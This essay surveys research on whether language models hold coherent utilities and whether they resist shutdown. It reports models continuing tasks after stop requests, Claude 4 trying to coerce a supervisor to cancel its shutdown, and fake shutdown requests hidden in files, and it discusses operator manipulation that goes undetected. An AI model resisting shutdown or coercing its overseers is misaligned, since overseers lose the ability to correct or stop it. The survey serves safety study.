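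A language model chooses each token using scores shaped by training, first on predicting human writing and then usually with rewards for good answers and finished tasks. It doesn't have to list the available actions, give each outcome a probability and multiply by a utility, and it doesn't build a tree of possible futures as MuZero does. But many models write out their reasoning before they act, and that reasoning may weigh consequences, such as a bug staying in the software if work stops now. Because later tokens depend on earlier ones, the reasoning can change the action. A language model could therefore choose like an expected-utility agent even if nobody designed it to.

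*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) shows that when a language model has to answer with a single token, the formula above is identical to conditional logit, an economic model in which a person picks the option with the highest sum of utility and random noise. If the scores for options A and B are 2 and 1 and the temperature is 1, the language model picks A 73 per cent of the time. But the match with conditional logit follows from how software draws tokens, so it would hold even if the scores were nonsense. The scores describe something like a preference only if they are consistent across many questions.

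### Do the choices fit one utility function?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this on 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked each model which of two it preferred. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with a mean μ and a variance v to allow for inconsistent answers:

$$\Pr(\text{model chooses } x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{v_x+v_y}}\right)$$

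Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

Utility functions fit the models' choices better as models became larger. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, whereas random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of them. Mazeika and colleagues also compared the utility of a lottery, such as an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing, with the average utility of its outcomes. The two were closer in more capable models, even when the model had to supply the probabilities itself, as with the possible winners of an election. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

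The method may make the preferences look somewhat more coherent than they are. A model that must answer "A" or "B" can't report that it has no preference, so the test can't distinguish a preferential gap from indifference. The researchers also asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always chose the first option listed would count as exactly indifferent between all the options.

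A further worry is that a model's answer has no consequences for it. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models start work on whichever task they chose. More capable models again had stronger preferences, with fewer cycles. The models also had some preferences that their training doesn't obviously explain. For example, they were more likely to choose the shorter of two versions of a task when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative.

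These results suggest that the fitted utilities describe choices between two options quite well. There is much weaker evidence that the models use these utilities elsewhere, as an expected-utility agent would. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven models, and these predicted 94.4 per cent of choices not used in the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model ranked either high or low.

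Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the entry written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have written better entries, because those written after a plain appeal for effort won 76.8 per cent of comparisons. Entries written for a sponsor with a harmful cause were worse, winning only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with entries that had no sponsor.

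An expected-utility agent might still ignore the sponsor if it thought that the competition was fictional or that extra effort wouldn't affect the result, so the null result doesn't show that the models have no utilities. But it shows that we can't infer a model's incentives from its answers to forced choices, however well a utility function fits those answers.

A proper test of whether a model maximizes expected utility must measure its beliefs as well as its choices. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked each model for the probability that a patient was ill, and separately asked it to diagnose illness, diagnose health or defer. They then looked for the penalties for each kind of error that best explained its decisions. Suppose the penalty is 4 for a missed illness, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for deferring. If the model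 puts the chance of illness at 0.3, the expected penalty is 0.7 for diagnosing illness, 1.2 for diagnosing health and 0.5 for deferring, so it should defer. At 0.6, it should diagnose illness, because the expected penalty for doing so falls to 0.4.

Yamin and colleagues found that the models' decisions substantially, but not perfectly, matched those implied by their beliefs and fitted costs. All of the models were poor at describing the costs that explained their decisions and at adopting different costs on request. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) found that the probabilities models state often leave out information that affects their decisions, though the omission is slight in the strongest models.

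Preferences about time look less orderly. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) found extreme and inconsistent impatience in Qwen3 models when it tested them with more than a standard questionnaire. Time preferences bear on shutdown because a more patient agent has more to lose by stopping. If those preferences are unstable, the agent has no single value of staying on to use in an expected-utility calculation.

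Mazeika and colleagues did report one result related to shutdown. They described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and found that larger models ranked these futures lower when the reversal was more severe. They note that this doesn't mean the models actively resist changes to their values. Given Zhou and Ackerman's result, it is only weak evidence that they would.

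### Interrupting a model during a task

The direct way to test this is to give a model a task and tell it to stop before it has finished. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad describes such an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), which he considers the most comprehensive so far. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, which each model had to request one at a time. Partway through, they told each model that its next request would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

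According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Adding an instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When explicitly told to shut down even if this interfered with its task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs. Its rate fell to 2 per cent when it was told that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

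Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind (2025) tried clearer instructions in a similar experiment with three leading models. Thorstad reports that resistance disappeared when the instructions gave shutdown priority and explained how to comply. The models also did not resist when they learned they would be wiped and replaced with a more capable system, where one would most expect to see a wish to survive. In another variation, the shutdown request came after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models always complied.

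Thorstad accepts that the experiments show resistance in some current systems, but doesn't think we can learn much from them about catastrophe. They used a single task that involved no serious harm, and when models were explicitly told to allow shutdown, most of the resistance came from one model, Grok 4. He thinks the results for the other twelve could even count as evidence against widespread resistance. That is fair for models given the instruction, but too generous for models without it, since o3 and GPT-5 then resisted about as often as Grok 4.

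In one test, Anthropic's Claude 4 was given fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down, and it tried to coerce the supervisor into cancelling. Most experiments only measure how a model responds to a shutdown, but in this one the model acted to prevent it.

### ShutdownMod

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested newer models in more varied situations. They took recordings of agents at work, cut each one off at some point and inserted a request to shut down. The model under test then had to continue from there. The recordings came from three collections:

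- SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix bugs in real software
- Terminal-Bench 2, in which they carry out tasks by typing commands
- SWE-chat, which contains real developers' conversations with coding agents

The combination of seven models, 50 recordings from each collection, six versions of the request and ten points of interruption gave 63,000 tests. The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or first ask for a check of the request's digital signature. Postponing, refusing or trying to continue the task counted as non-compliance. The researchers blocked any further work, so a model could only attempt to continue.

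Overall, the models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. In some of the remaining tests, they did not cleanly stop either. On Terminal-Bench, for instance, they neither stopped nor tried to continue in another 6 per cent of replies.

The researchers had earlier run the two benchmarks without any verification, so the shutdown request arrived as plain text with no identified sender. They also hid fake shutdown requests in files that the agents read during Terminal-Bench tasks. The agents should have ignored these and kept working. The table gives each model's rate of non-compliance with genuine requests as a percentage, and the last column gives the number of fake requests that stopped it.

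| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench, no verification | Stopped by fake requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 47.5 | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 6.7 | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 29.1 | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 7.3 | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 12 of 32 |
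| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 1 of 32 |

When a stop request is unverified, some of what looks like resistance is probably caution about who sent it. Anthropic's Fable 5 failed to comply with 23 per cent of unverified requests on Terminal-Bench but complied with all the signed ones. Only one fake request stopped it. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always stopped when asked, but it usually stopped for fake requests too. A low rate of non-compliance is therefore not enough to make a model safe, since an outsider might be able to switch it off.

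The signature check may not explain the whole improvement. With the same change, the models were also told that a trusted operator existed and were reminded with each request that they could verify the request. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol obtained a confirmed signature in only 7 per cent of Terminal-Bench tests but registered a stop in 99.7 per cent.

Some models carried on even after the check had confirmed the request. On SWE-chat, 60.8 per cent of non-compliant replies came after a confirmation, as did 25.1 per cent on SWE-bench and 11.4 per cent on Terminal-Bench, but non-compliant replies were few. Combining these shares with the overall totals gives a non-compliance rate for confirmed requests of about 1.1 per cent on SWE-chat, 0.3 per cent on SWE-bench and 0.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench. Without a confirmation, the rates were about 2, 2 and 6 per cent. The models chose whether to check, so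 this difference doesn't show that checking made them comply.

Biyani and colleagues used another AI model to label the reason given in each non-compliant reply. The main ones, as percentages of the labelled replies, were:

| Collection | Task comes first | Nearly finished | Request seems suspicious | Agrees to stop, but chooses "postpone" | No reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 12.0 | 14.4 | 7.8 | 1.8 | 52.1 |
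| Terminal-Bench | 22.0 | 5.4 | 38.6 | 0.0 | 23.9 |
| SWE-chat | 25.8 | 8.0 | 20.7 | 18.5 | 9.1 |

Replies that put the task first made up less than 1 per cent of all replies in each collection. Some of the other replies showed hardly any resistance. Qwen's highest non-compliance rate on SWE-chat was 18.2 per cent, for a simple request to stop. Nearly half of the labelled non-compliant replies to that request, most of them from Qwen, accepted the shutdown but used the command that postpones it.

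The models may also have behaved well because they detected that they were being tested. Two other language models rated how likely transcripts were to be evaluations, and gave the benchmark transcripts average scores of about 0.95 and 0.98 out of 1. SWE-chat scored 0.79, slightly below the 0.81 for transcripts from real use. Non-compliance was also low on SWE-chat, so test detection is unlikely to explain all of the good behaviour, although these ratings may not match what the tested models detected.

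### Three explanations for carrying on

When a model keeps working after a request to stop, it may have reasoned, as an expected-utility agent would, that stopping would prevent it from achieving its goal. It may instead have misunderstood what people want, because they instructed it both to finish the task and to stop. Or it may be continuing out of habit, because training has often rewarded it for finishing tasks and seldom for abandoning them.

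The best evidence that models resist shutdown because they misunderstand the request is that clearer instructions reduce resistance. One added instruction almost eliminated it in o3 and GPT-5, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda's instructions eliminated it in all three models they tested. In some ShutdownMod replies, the model also misread the request. After a warning that it had used 95 per cent of its token budget and must stop, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Misunderstanding explains less well why Grok 4 usually kept going after being told to shut down even if that interfered with its task, or why some models carried on after confirming a signature.

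But an expected-utility agent could respond to clearer instructions in the same way. Suppose a language model controls the coffee robot, and its goal is to do whatever its instructions rank highest. If the instructions mention only coffee, V_on is higher than V_off, so the robot has a reason to keep going. If they rank shutdown above coffee, V_off is higher once someone asks the robot to stop, so it stops. The new instructions changed the robot's utilities, and the robot may have understood both sets of instructions perfectly.

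If a model lets itself be shut down when clearly told to, that is evidence against a strong desire to survive for its own sake, but not against instrumental reasoning. A model without any lasting goal could still find a new reason to stay on in each task people give it. How worrying this is depends largely on whether people can always override the task with a plain instruction, as they eventually could with Grok 4 in nearly every run.

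Changing what the model would lose by stopping is a better test for instrumental reasoning. If someone has cancelled the coffee order, an expected-utility agent has no reason to continue, but a robot acting from habit might. ShutdownMod makes a similar comparison. One version of its request says that the team has cancelled the task and won't use the changes. That version had the lowest non-compliance of the six in every collection, at 0.5, 1.1 and 0.3 per cent. The version with a scheduled shutdown, which leaves the task as valuable as before, had 1.0, 6.4 and 1.2 per cent.

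One would expect this if models take account of the goal, but it fits misunderstanding equally well, because cancelling the task also removes the conflict between the instructions. The requests also differed in other ways, and a blunt order to stop, which didn't cancel anything, had a rate of only 1.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's variation with a finished task is ambiguous in the same way, because a model that has submitted its answers has no goal to protect and no conflict to resolve.

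Habit best fits the replies that continue the task without comment. More than half of the non-compliant replies on SWE-bench gave no reason, as did about half of the few non-compliant replies that followed a cancellation on either benchmark. In the runs without verification, 77 per cent of non-compliant replies neither stopped nor chose to postpone or refuse. A language model that has just read a long record of an agent typing commands may give a high probability to another command. If so, one might expect non-compliance to rise as the record gets longer. It rose on SWE-bench, from 0.3 per cent near the start to 1.2 per cent near the end, but stayed flat on SWE-chat and fell towards the end on Terminal-Bench.

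A model's stated reasons can't show whether it weighed the consequences of its choice. Biyani and colleagues warn that their labels don't establish an agent's underlying motives. A model that writes "the task comes first" may have weighed the consequences or may have produced a plausible justification for a habit, and one that gives no reason may still have weighed them. In the medical experiments, models couldn't accurately describe the costs that explained their own decisions, which adds to the doubt.

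More informative experiments would change one factor at a time. Researchers could keep the instructions equally clear and vary only whether someone else will finish the task. This should matter to a model that calculates the consequences of stopping, and much less to one that acts from habit. Researchers could also compare copies of the same model before and after training that rewards stopping halfway through unrelated tasks. If habit is the cause, a modest amount of this training should remove the behaviour, even when stopping would lose a lot of work.

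The most direct test would give the model a way to make a shutdown request less likely, and vary how well that method works, how much work a shutdown would destroy, and what the model must give up to use it. An expected-utility agent should interfere only when these three quantities satisfy the shutdown inequality. Cullen and colleagues took a step toward this test by letting small models give something up to influence their shutdown. ShutdownMod can't detect such interference because each of its tests begins after the shutdown request has arrived. As its researchers acknowledge, an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would score as fully compliant.
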